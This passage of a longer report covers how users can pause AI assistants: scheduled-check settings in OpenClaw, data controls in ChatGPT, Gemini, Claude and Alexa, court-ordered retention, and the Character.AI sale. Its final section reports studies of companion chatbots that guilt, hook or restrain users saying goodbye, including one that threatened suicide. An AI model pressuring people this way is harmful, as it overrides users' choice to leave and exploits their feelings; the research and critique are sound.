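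Skipping every missed job would also be wrong. Missed morning briefings from August can be skipped, but a monthly job that checks whether the rent has gone out should run as soon as the assistant is back. OpenClaw applies its skip setting to all recurring jobs. A better design would give each job its own rule when the user creates it: run once on return, skip, or expire after a certain date. When the assistant resumed, the harness would show the missed jobs and hold them until the user had reviewed them. For now, OpenClaw's users can turn on the skip setting before they leave and go through one-off reminders by hand.

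### Urgent matters

A longer interval between checks delays everything, including urgent emails. If emails arrive at random times, they wait 15 minutes on average when the assistant checks every 30 minutes, and two hours when it checks every four hours. If an airline changes a flight and the user has 90 minutes to respond, an assistant that checks every 30 minutes will always find the email in time, but one that checks every four hours has only a 37.5 percent chance. If the assistant's active hours end at 22:00, an email sent at 22:05 waits until morning.

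The filter that keeps a heartbeat quiet can also drop urgent messages. In the April version of OpenClaw, the harness dropped any reply that began or ended with the "nothing to report" acknowledgement if the rest was 300 characters or shorter. If the model mistakenly added the acknowledgement to a one-line warning about a gate change, the user never saw the warning.

Turning the heartbeat off could also block unrelated messages. The August release fixed two such faults. In one, immediate reminders from scripts disappeared, and in the other, users did not receive the warning that a job had switched itself off after repeated failures.

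The user and the assistant therefore need to agree on a rule that lets urgent matters bypass the slower schedule. It should name the senders or events that count as urgent, how the assistant may reach the user, and whether it applies at night. A harness can check a rule like "anything from the airline within two days of a flight, by text message, at any hour". If the rule is just "anything urgent", the model has to decide what qualifies, and a stranger can get through by writing "urgent" in the subject line.

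OpenClaw can run such a rule as a small script that calls the model only when the rule's condition is met. The script may run every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, without calling the model. For someone who reduced the frequency of checks for privacy, that is a lot of checks, and a filter at the mail provider that forwards only the airline's messages would expose less. Either way, the rule needs an alert for when it fails, because no messages arrive both when it has stopped working and when it has nothing to report.

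### Settings after an update

An update can undo a user's efforts to slow an assistant down, even if it doesn't change how often checks are scheduled. When OpenClaw turned heartbeats into ordinary jobs, it kept users' schedules and left disabled checks disabled. But it dropped the feature that suppressed duplicate messages, so the same check can now send the same news twice. It also dropped a rule that skipped a check when there was nowhere to deliver the result, so a check that the user had silenced by removing its destination could start reading the inbox again. OpenClaw's upgrade tool prints a note about both changes once, and advises users who relied on the old behaviour to review their delivery settings.

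Defaults can change too. The August release turned on event-driven triggers by default. According to OpenClaw, an upgrade applies the new default for a different setting, which controls messages between chat services, unless the user has set a value. If triggers follow the same rule, an upgrade will turn them on for a user who relied on the old default, but not for one who explicitly set them to off.

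Users can guard against this by writing down the settings they care about, even those that match the default, and by comparing the list of jobs before and after an update. The maker could do more by having the update compare the expected number of wake-ups and messages under the old and new versions, and keep the lower figure until the user agrees to the higher one.

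## Memory and recordings: pausing data collection without losing data

A user who has switched off an assistant's scheduled checks may still write to it, and the company that runs it may store and reuse those messages. Suppose someone asks their assistant in August about a lump on their neck. They want an answer, but they don't want the question saved in the assistant's memory. They also want everything that was in its memory in July to still be available in September.

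Companies offer five different controls over such data, and users easily take one for another.

- Not using memory: the assistant answers without drawing on what it has stored about the user.
- Not adding to memory: the assistant stores no new facts from the conversation.
- Not saving chats: the conversation stays out of the user's history.
- Not allowing training: the company doesn't use the conversation to improve its models.
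- Deleting: the company erases something it already holds.

If someone only turns off training, for instance, their mention of the lump stays in their chat history and perhaps in the assistant's memory. Deleting the chat may still leave a memory that the assistant made from it.

### Pausing memory and saved chats

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explain the ChatGPT controls in the table below. The Gemini details come from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the Claude details from Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and *Use incognito chats*, and the Alexa details from Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*.

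| Control | What it stops | What continues | How long data stay | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: Memory off | Using memory and adding to it | Saving chats | Chats stay until the user deletes them | Personalised answers |
| ChatGPT: Reference chat history off | Using past chats | Saving chats, using saved memories | What ChatGPT learned from chats goes within 30 days | That learned information |
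| ChatGPT: temporary chat | Saving, adding to memory, training | Using memory, if the user chose "Personalized" | A copy for up to 30 days | The chat, unless the user saves it |
| Gemini: Memory off | Using past chats to personalise answers | Saving chats and training on them, if Keep activity is on | 18 months by default | Personalised answers |
| Gemini: Keep activity off | Saving new chats in the history, training on them | Using chats to answer and for safety, with some human review | New chats for 72 hours | Gmail and other Workspace apps, tasks in a remote browser |
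| Claude: Pause memory | Using memory and adding to it | Saving chats, searching past chats | Memory and chats stay until the user deletes them | Personalised answers |
| Claude: incognito chat | Saving, adding to memory, training | Keeping a temporary copy | 30 days by default | The chat, and in the newest version also file creation and running code |
| Alexa: Don't save recordings | Keeping audio after processing | Sending audio to Amazon, keeping transcripts | Transcripts for 30 days after the last request in a chat | All existing recordings and voice IDs |
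| Alexa: microphones off | Recording by that device | Typed requests, other devices | Existing data, as before | Voice control and presence detection |

Switching off ChatGPT's Memory for August doesn't permanently keep that month's chats out of its memory. The chats stay in the history, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may draw new memories from them once Memory is on again, so the lump could become a memory in September. Turning off "Reference chat history" deletes data from before the pause. A user who turns it off on 1 August may, by the end of the month, have lost what ChatGPT had learned from their earlier chats. ChatGPT could learn from the saved chats again, but it might not learn the same things.

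A temporary chat serves this user better, since it adds nothing to memory and doesn't change what is already stored. The user has to choose between "Personalized" and "Unpersonalized" before the first message. This choice has existed since 27 August 2026, as Notebookcheck reports, and "Unpersonalized" is the default. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one and can add to ChatGPT's memory.

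Claude's "Pause memory" comes closest to the data-free pause. Claude keeps its existing memories and never adds the chats from the pause, even after the user turns memory back on. But the August chats remain in the history, where a separate search feature for paying users can find them. In some organisations that set their own retention period, Claude deletes memories that nobody has updated within that period, even during a pause, so a six-month absence under a 90-day rule would erase most of them. Anthropic also writes that both ordinary memory and memory for sensitive topics "will be on" after a pause, but it is unclear whether this applies to users who had never turned on the second. Those users should check, because the sensitive topics include health.

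Alexa's "Don't save recordings" is the most destructive of these controls because it erases every recording from before the pause, along with the voice IDs Alexa uses to tell household members apart. The microphone button leaves stored data alone. It disconnects power to the microphones, so it is the only control in the table that prevents collection instead of limiting what happens to the data afterwards.

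### Training and deletion

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, give the rules on training and deletion for their products. Gemini has no separate training switch for written chats, so the user has to turn off Keep activity or use temporary chats to keep them out of training.

| Control | What it stops or removes | What continues or remains | How long data stay | What the user loses |
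|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: training off | Training on the user's chats | Saving chats, training on chats the user rates | Chats stay until the user deletes them | No feature |
| Claude: training off | Future training on old and new chats | Training runs already under way | Chats stay until the user deletes them, feedback for 5 years | No feature |
| ChatGPT: deleting a chat | The chat | Memories saved from it, files saved separately | Up to 30 days, or longer for security or legal reasons | The chat, for good |
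| Gemini: deleting activity | The chat history | Chats that human reviewers have seen | Reviewed chats for up to 3 years | The chats, and answers personalised from them |
| Claude: deleting a chat | The chat | Memories made from it | Up to 30 days, but 2 years if Anthropic's systems flagged it | The chat |
| Alexa: deleting recordings and transcripts | Recordings, transcripts and typed requests | Records of what Alexa did, attachments, data held by makers of add-ons | No fixed period | Some personalisation, possibly voice ID |

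Amazon also lets users decide whether it may use their voice recordings to improve its services.

Rating an answer can override a user's choice about training. If someone who has opted out gives ChatGPT's reply about the lump a thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. When a user sends Google such feedback, the company also collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploads and data from connected apps, and it keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years. Users have no obvious way to complain about an answer without giving away its content.

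If a user allows Anthropic to train on their chats, the company may keep de-identified copies for up to five years. This applies to new chats and to old ones the user resumes, so adding one line to a chat from last year can extend how long Anthropic keeps it.

Users also have to delete data everywhere a copy is stored. For ChatGPT, that can include the chat, the saved memory, the memory summary, the file library and the connected app. Amazon and Anthropic both acknowledge that deleting data doesn't remove its influence from models already trained on it.

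### When a feature depends on stored history

When a service ties features to stored history, users have to choose between privacy and function. Gemini's Keep activity setting is the clearest example. With the setting off, Gemini can't look anything up in the user's Gmail or carry out tasks that need a remote browser or computer. Someone who doesn't use Gemini in August loses nothing, and Gemini regains access to their connected apps when they turn the setting back on. The restriction affects people who want to keep using Gemini with their mail without leaving a record.

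Some of this dependence is hard to avoid. An assistant can't recognise a voice without keeping some record of it, and a task that runs for a week can't rely on chats that disappear after 72 hours. But Gemini needs an email only while it is summarising it. On Android, Gemini can still use the Phone, Messages and WhatsApp apps with Keep activity off, so connecting to another app doesn't always require a saved history. Google writes that Workspace is unavailable "at this time", which suggests that the restriction could change.

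Gemini's Keep activity setting also ties chat history to training, so a user who wants a history of their ordinary chats has to accept training on them. ChatGPT and Claude let users keep the history and refuse the training, so the link is a product decision rather than a technical need.

### The Echo setting that Amazon withdrew

Until March 2025, some owners of Amazon's Echo speakers could choose "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which kept the audio of their commands on the device. Amazon ended the option on 28 March, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature*. The company explained that it was adding generative AI features to Alexa that rely on cloud processing. It automatically switched affected users to "Don't save recordings".

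The old setting protected less than its name suggested. The device turned speech into text, and Amazon still received the text, as a discussion on TWiT pointed out, but it didn't get people's voices or the sounds in the room. Under the replacement, Amazon also gets the audio and deletes it after processing, so users now have to trust Amazon to delete recordings it previously never received.

Amazon said that less than 0.03 percent of customers used the setting. This is weak evidence of how many wanted it, because it worked only on three models, in the United States and in English. If, for example, one customer in a hundred met those conditions, 0.03 percent of all customers would be 3 percent of those who could have used it. Some eligible customers may also never have found it in the menus.

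A user who pauses an assistant risks having the company change a setting while they are away. When Anthropic changed its terms in 2025, it gave existing users until 8 October to decide whether to allow training. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Someone who was away at the time would therefore still have been asked on their return, whereas an Echo owner would have returned to a speaker that was already sending audio.

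### The court order to keep deleted chats

A court order may also prevent a company from keeping its promise to delete data. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and on 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers believed that deleted chats might contain evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles.

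The order covered users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, including their temporary chats, but not users of the Enterprise and Edu plans. It also covered business customers using OpenAI's API, unless OpenAI had agreed to retain none of their data. The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved and continue preserving data from accounts that the publishers had flagged.

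Because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, the order could also cover chats that users deleted in late April, before the judge issued it. During those months, the delete button looked the same and still removed the chat from the user's screen, so nothing in the app showed that the chat had not been erased. OpenAI's current rules still allow it to keep deleted chats longer than 30 days when the law requires it.

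The order didn't publish anyone's chats or let OpenAI train on them, but it shows that a court can suspend a company's plan to delete data after 30 days. The only safeguards a user can fully rely on are that the company never received the data or can't read it.

### The sale of Character.AI

Stored data can also pass to a new owner while the user is away. Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the platform at auction for just over $32 million. The buyer is to receive adult users' chat histories along with the app and the models, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). The sale still needs approval from a court in Delaware, which has set a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

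Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* quotes the company's defence that it is selling a working service, not selling data to a data buyer. The data move with the platform so that users can still open their accounts. The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them.

Including user data in the sale is partly good for returning users, because a sale without it would have erased their characters and conversations. Excluding minors' data protects their privacy, but they lose what they had stored unless Character.AI arranges something else. The exclusion may also miss some minors. More than 2.1 million of the 21 million American accounts have a stated age under 18, and if the company relies on stated ages, the chats of teenagers who claimed to be adults will go to the buyer.

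Forty-two state attorneys general asked the court to reject bankrupt Character.AI's sale of user data, which includes chats about self-harm, eating disorders and thoughts of suicide. They argue that the contract doesn't oblige the buyer to honour Character.AI's privacy commitments or its users' deletion requests, and that the buyer could resell the data without telling anyone, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. The buyer was formed one day before Character.AI selected it as the lead bidder, and its owners are unknown.

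Users had little reason to expect this. The privacy policy allowed the company to disclose information in a sale of its assets, but a separate notice stated that it did not sell personal information for money (Crowell & Moring, *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). When users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it replied that it would share nothing without their permission, according to a court filing described in Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026). Such a promise shows only what the model is likely to write, because the model has no control over what the company does with its servers.

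The judge ordered that a privacy ombudsman be appointed to advise on the sale. Anita Gurumurthy, who directs the Indian organisation IT for Change, has proposed that the law require companies to notify users before a transfer, so that users can delete their data first. Such a notice would help someone on a long pause only if it reached them outside the app and left them enough time to act.

### Taking chats and memories elsewhere

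A user could avoid these risks by exporting everything, deleting it from the service and importing it again in September. This currently works poorly because the exported copies are incomplete and importing them is unreliable.

ChatGPT's export is a ZIP file with the chat history and other account data. According to OpenAI, it can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours. Someone who requests it the evening before a trip may find an expired link when they return. It's safer to request it more than a week ahead and to open the file before deleting anything, because OpenAI can't restore a deleted chat.

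Claude's export includes all its memories. To move memories from another assistant to Claude, Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* recommends a prompt that asks the old assistant to list everything it has stored about the user. The user then pastes the answer into Claude. The prompt also asks the old assistant to confirm that the list is complete, but it may do so even if it left something out. Anthropic calls the import experimental, and Claude may keep the user's current project but drop personal details unrelated to work, such as their allergies or facts about their sister.

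Importing old chats can also change what a company may do with them. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, Google saves imported chats and memories in the user's Gemini activity and uses them to train its models. Someone who had refused to let OpenAI train on their conversations could therefore let Google train on the same conversations by importing them. Users can delete all the chats from one imported file together.

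### Erasure and portability under the GDPR

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain cases. A company must erase data if, for instance, it no longer needs them, it processed them unlawfully, or the person has withdrawn the consent it relied on and it has no other legal basis for using them. It may refuse if it needs the data for legal claims or if EU or national law requires it to keep them.

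Article 20, the right to portability, is narrower, covering only data that the person has provided and that the company processes by automated means under a contract or with consent. The company must supply this data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and send it directly to another company where technically feasible. The article does not require the other company to import it.

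The right to erasure can cover a conclusion that the assistant drew by itself, because personal data include any information that relates to an identifiable person. The right to portability covers only data "provided" by that person. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines that this includes what a service observes about the person's use of it, but not what it infers from those observations.

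| What the assistant has stored | Right to erasure | Right to portability |
|---|---|---|
| "Has a scan on 4 September", which the user wrote | Yes | Yes |
| A log of when the user writes | Yes | Yes |
| "Anxious about illness", which the assistant inferred | Yes | Probably not |

A user can request the third item under Article 15, the right of access, which covers all personal data but doesn't require a format that another assistant can import. Claude's export contains every memory, which is more than Article 20 seems to require.

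How a European user can stop a company from processing their data also depends on the legal basis the company chooses. Google relies on consent for Gemini's Memory feature, so the user can withdraw that consent. A later section covers whether they may lose anything by doing so. Google relies on its legitimate interests when it uses data to improve its models, so the user has to object to that use instead.

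Taking a name off a chat doesn't necessarily end these rights, because a rare diagnosis and the name of a village may be enough to identify someone. But under Article 11, a company that can't tell whose data it holds doesn't have to search for a person's data unless that person supplies information that makes this possible. This may well apply to the reviewed chats that Google disconnects from accounts and keeps for up to three years.

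Article 18 is the closest thing in the GDPR to a pause. Under it, a company may store someone's data but generally do nothing else with them. It applies in only four situations, such as a dispute over the data's accuracy, and wanting a temporary pause isn't one of them.

### A pause that would pass

Existing products already contain most of the parts of a data-free pause, but no product in the tables combines them.

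Collection has to stop at the source. A speaker should cut the power to its microphone, as Amazon's button does. For mail and calendars, the harness or the mail provider should suspend the assistant's access so that no copy reaches the company. To let the user ask questions during the pause, the assistant needs a mode like the unpersonalised temporary chat, and the company should state how long it keeps its copy of the chat.

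The company should then seal the stored data instead of deleting them. It could encrypt the chats and memories and leave the only key with the user. Encryption normally disables some features. Claude can't search past chats for organisations that manage their own encryption keys, for instance. During a pause this doesn't matter, because nobody is using the search. A court could still order the company to keep the sealed data, and a buyer could still acquire them, but neither could read them without the key.

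However, a user who loses the key would lose all the sealed data. Some people would prefer a weaker seal, in which the company keeps the key and promises not to use it. Users could then recover their data after forgetting a password, but a court or a new owner could have the data unsealed. Neither kind of seal protects copies already given to human reviewers or used in training.

The user also needs to know how long their data will stay sealed. A company might hold it for a year and send a warning by email a month before deleting anything. It should also ask the user what to do with deletion timers that are already running. If a Gemini user has set their history to delete itself after three months, it will be empty when they return from a three-month absence. Some users chose that setting for privacy and would want the deletion to continue, while others would be dismayed to lose their history.

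Before the pause begins, the service should give the user an export that lists each memory with its date, the chat it came from, and whether the user stated it or the assistant inferred it. The service should also be able to import this file. A user or regulator could test this by importing the file into an empty account and comparing its memories with the originals.

When the user returns, the memories, settings and connections should be as they were, with nothing added from the time of the pause. If the service's terms, defaults or owner have changed, it should show the user the changes and wait for an answer before unsealing the data. An automatic reconnection like Gemini's should also wait until the user has had a chance to mark August's mail as off limits.

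## Companion chatbots that hold on to a departing user

Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. To interrupt one, the user only has to close the app. But many people say goodbye first, as they would to a person, and some apps use their reply to the goodbye to keep them talking.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first measured how often people announce that they are leaving. They searched three sets of chatbot conversations for 60 parting phrases, such as "ttyl", and found at least one in 11.5 to 23.2 percent of conversations in each set. The share could exceed half in long conversations. An app can therefore often tell that a user is about to leave, especially after a long conversation.

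The researchers then tested six of the most downloaded companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and said goodbye. Two researchers judged whether the companion's reply to the goodbye was manipulative. PolyBuzz sent a manipulative reply 59 percent of the time, Talkie 57 percent, Replika 31 percent, Character.AI 26.5 percent and Chai 13.5 percent. Flourish, a wellness app, never did. The study's average of 37.4 percent leaves out Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31 percent.

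| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer to a question | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% |
| Restraint | Claims that the user can't leave, or describes holding them back | 13% |
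| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent, presumably because some replies used two tactics. The most common tactic is also the mildest, since a polite host might say "Leaving already?" Excluding it would still leave an average of about 25 percent for the five apps.

The audit doesn't show that the companies intended this. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, the developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. Chai trained its chatbot to treat a user's departure as a failure, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. The characters may also matter. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and a character written as a jealous lover will probably give jealous replies.

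### How long people stayed, and why

To test whether the replies keep people chatting, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. The software then told them to send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. The experiment left out the sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye. A button for ending the conversation appeared, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

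In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The last column gives that rating on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average stay afterwards | Messages sent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
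| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

All five replies kept people longer. The study's headline figure is an increase of up to 14 times in the number of messages, from a very low base. The most effective reply kept people for an extra minute and 22 seconds on average.

That reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", and anyone who wants to know what it is has to write back. The researchers tested only one sentence per tactic, so the wording may explain the result as much as the tactic does. The participants were also told to say goodbye, during a paid task, to a chatbot they had just started using. Someone in a hurry might leave sooner, and someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might stay much longer.

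Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing" replies. Anger explained some of the extra messages after every manipulative reply but none of the extra time, which is consistent with people sending short, irritated answers. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed, and guilt played no measurable part. Among 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, 75 percent repeated that they were leaving and 43 percent answered politely. One person who was told they couldn't go offered to talk again after eight that evening.

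A third experiment, with 1,160 people, tested "one more thing" again after conversations of five and 15 minutes, and it worked equally well after both. Curiosity ratings rose from about 51 to 68 out of 100, while enjoyment stayed the same.

The harm to the company depends on how obvious the pressure is. Restraint and emotional neglect made readers much more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and think that the company deserved to be sued. "One more thing" had no significant effect on any of these ratings, so a company that wants to avoid complaints has little reason to give up the tactic that works best. De Freitas, quoted in Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025), advised app makers to reconsider these tactics or "consider maybe only using some of them". A company could follow the second suggestion by keeping the subtle ones. However, the readers were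 rating a fictional company, and real users who see the same hook every evening may tire of it.

Curiosity is less likely to keep users in a conversation when they notice that a reply is meant to manipulate them, according to *The Prompt* (HBS AI Institute, 2026), a later summary of the research.

### Why a working exit button isn't enough

In the experiment, the exit button was prominent and it worked, but the chatbot pressured users to stay after they said they were leaving. A control is weaker than it appears if it works only for people who can withstand an argument about using it.

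Like Summer Yue's "Do not do that", a goodbye is an ordinary message that goes to the model, while the software around the model does nothing. For a user who expects a goodbye to end the conversation, the chatbot fails the first of the five tests. If its reply blames the user or claims that the chatbot will suffer, it also fails the fifth, because it treats the user worse for interrupting.

A chatbot that pressures a departing user to stay isn't corrigible in Soares and colleagues' sense. In the off-switch game, a decision changed by that pressure would no longer show what the user wants.

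The harness could fix much of this. De Freitas and colleagues detected goodbyes with simple word matching, and a manual check confirmed that the method was accurate. An app could recognise goodbyes the same way and send a fixed farewell instead of the model's reply. The neutral reply in the main experiment warmly wished people a calm and peaceful day, and most of them then left within seconds.

A personal assistant sometimes has a good reason to add something when a user is leaving, such as "Your hotel room is on hold until midnight." Unlike "one more thing," this message gives the information at once, and the user can leave without answering.

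### Longer relationships

The experiments lasted minutes, which may be why guilt had no effect. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot as young adults, most of them for at least three months. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats.

When one woman wanted to leave a Character.AI companion that had become possessive, it threatened to kill itself. The character came from a book in which he has a mental illness, so the model may have been staying in role, but the threat frightened her enough that she avoided such relationships afterwards. Another woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. A man who tried to leave the app Kindroid went back because its animated characters seemed so alive.

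In one app, the companion blocked a user after arguments, and she had to win it back. The arguments used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. This is close to a direct charge for an interruption, although Chen and Hiniker have only her account of it.

These interviews support the farewell study but don't replicate it. They show that such behaviour also occurs outside companion apps, but not how common it is, because there were only 16 participants and some had already posted about their relationships online. Six of the 16 had their relationship with a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok. When one of the six told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, its reply raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it once his life improved. De Freitas and colleagues left general-purpose assistants out of their audit, so its percentages don't apply to those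 assistants.

### Guilt on the deletion screen

Companies used guilt to discourage people from leaving long before companion chatbots existed. Designers call this confirmshaming. For example, the button for declining an offer might read "No, I like paying full price". De Freitas and colleagues cite research on social media that also found obstacles to deleting an account, such as having to confirm by email or use a desktop browser.

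*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) lists barriers to account deletion among 37 manipulative designs that could appear in chatbots. The list is drawn from earlier research on other technology, with examples from chatbots added where available, so it doesn't measure how many apps have such barriers.

A deletion screen is easier to regulate than a conversation because it shows every user much the same text, and a regulator can photograph it. But if the app sends the user back to the companion for a last talk, the pressure to stay comes in a conversation that differs each time. The deletion page should therefore work without a conversation. It can include a warning that the chats will be permanently deleted, which the user needs to know, but there is no reason to add that the companion will miss the user.

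### Reminders to take a break

Some laws instead require the app to suggest a break, usually after two or three hours of continuous use.

The evidence that reminders shorten use is limited and comes from smartphone use. In *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025), participants' average use fell by 6 percent, from about 41.5 hours a week to 39, while they received notifications about how long they had used their apps. When the notifications stopped, it rose to about 42.5 hours. A reminder may help only while it keeps appearing, and people who see it every day may learn to dismiss it.

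Laws often require two different reminders, sometimes in the same notice: one to take a break and one that the chatbot isn't human. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo object to the second, arguing that people often confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and won't judge them. Laestadius told The Independent that the evidence doesn't support the idea that people become less attached when they remember the chatbot isn't human.

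Such a reminder could also do harm. Someone who turned to a chatbot out of loneliness may feel worse when told that nobody is there. *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, from the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, describes the most serious concern, that a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who longs to be with the companion. The argument rests on earlier research and individual cases, and the two researchers call for studies of how best to deliver reminders. They expect less risk in less emotional conversations. A fixed timer goes off regardless of the user's emotional state, so an app should at least be able to delay the reminder while a user is in distress and offer human help first.

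Heavy use isn't always a sign of compulsion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion chatbot or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

### The rules in California, New York and China

California's SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires an operator that knows a user is a minor to show a notice by default at least every three hours of continuing conversation (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). The notice must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version would also have required reasonable steps against emotionally manipulative ways of increasing engagement. That duty, which the enacted law omits, would have covered the farewell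 tactics.

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* lists the default settings for children, which only a parent can change: no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day, no push notifications and, with some exceptions from the age of 16, no lasting memory of conversations. Operators must also provide usage reminders and regular notices that the chatbot is an AI.

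The new law may affect adults too. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that an operator must either determine every user's age or protect everyone as if they were minors. If an operator chose the second option, an adult would face the one-hour limit until the operator knew they weren't a child.

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and covers users of all ages. It requires a reminder at least every three hours that the companion is an AI, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mondaq's *State "Companion Bot" Laws*.

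China published draft rules on human-like AI services at the end of 2025. Singer and Sheehan (2026) say they target addiction and other psychological harm. The draft would have required providers to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, offer a convenient exit and not obstruct users who want to end a session (Mayer Brown, 2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other authorities adopted the final rules on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. Article 19 of the final rules requires a convenient way to exit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*.

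Early court action has concerned graver harm than keeping users from leaving. Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker in January 2026, accusing the company of preying on children and leading them to self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first case of its kind by a state.

Whether a personal assistant falls under the California law depends on how it behaves. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It excludes tools used only for purposes such as customer service, and voice assistants that don't form such a relationship. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) warns that the distinction may not always be clear. The law probably doesn't cover an assistant that sorts mail, but it might cover one that also remembers its user's worries and asks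 about them each morning.

### Reminding users or letting them go

A duty to remind helps someone who has lost track of time and hasn't thought of leaving, but it doesn't help someone who is already saying goodbye. A duty not to obstruct protects that person. In the audit, the manipulative replies came after only four exchanges, long before a timer set for two or three hours would have gone off. An app could meet the duty to remind by showing every reminder on schedule, even if it answered each goodbye with "You're leaving already?"

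A duty not to obstruct applies whenever the user decides to leave, whether after two minutes or five hours. It also doesn't burden people who want to stay, whereas a reminder interrupts them.

The word "obstruct" is too vague. A hidden exit button clearly obstructs the user, but a regulator might not think that "Please don't leave" does. A more precise rule could require the chatbot to acknowledge a goodbye without asking a question, withholding anything or claiming that it will suffer. This would rule out all six tactics.

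Reminders are easier to enforce, since an inspector only has to time them. But De Freitas and colleagues have shown that testing goodbyes is practical too. A regulator could send each app 200 goodbyes and count the replies that break the rule. With that sample size, an app that breaks the rule 1 percent of the time would still have about a 13 percent chance of showing no violations (0.99²⁰⁰). The regulator would also have to test long-standing accounts, since an app may treat long-term users differently from new ones.

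### Endings that the user controls

A rule that made every chatbot go silent at the first goodbye could hurt people who are attached to one. De Freitas and colleagues mention that when Replika removed erotic roleplay, users reported reactions similar to grief, though they had lost only a feature. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) treats it as a problem both that a relationship with a companion has no natural end and that the company may end it anyway by shutting down the product.

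Time limits can also end conversations abruptly. A 15-year-old who reaches the one-hour limit may be in the middle of describing a bad day. A warning ten minutes before the end, and a way to reach a person afterwards, would make the limit less harsh without extending it.

Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship with grace. Joshi and colleagues ask for natural breaks in conversation and simple exits. To turn this into a setting, an app could let users choose their kind of ending in advance, while they are calm:

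- a one-line goodbye, after which the conversation closes
- a last exchange of fixed length, such as five messages, in which the companion may look back on what they have talked about
- a gradual ending over several weeks, with shorter conversations each time and no messages in between

The longer versions should start only when the user asks for them, and the user should be able to skip the rest at any point. Otherwise, a "gentle ending" would become another way to delay people. The five-message ending served the people who chose it if they enjoyed it and left when it was over, but not if they stayed on out of curiosity or annoyance. De Freitas's measures could help show which happened.

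Users who return need the same care. The woman who had doubted her decision to delete Replika logged in again years later for the interviews, and her companion told her how much it had missed her. Some people would find that comforting, but someone who had taken a deliberate break might take it as a reproach, so a neutral welcome is the safer default.

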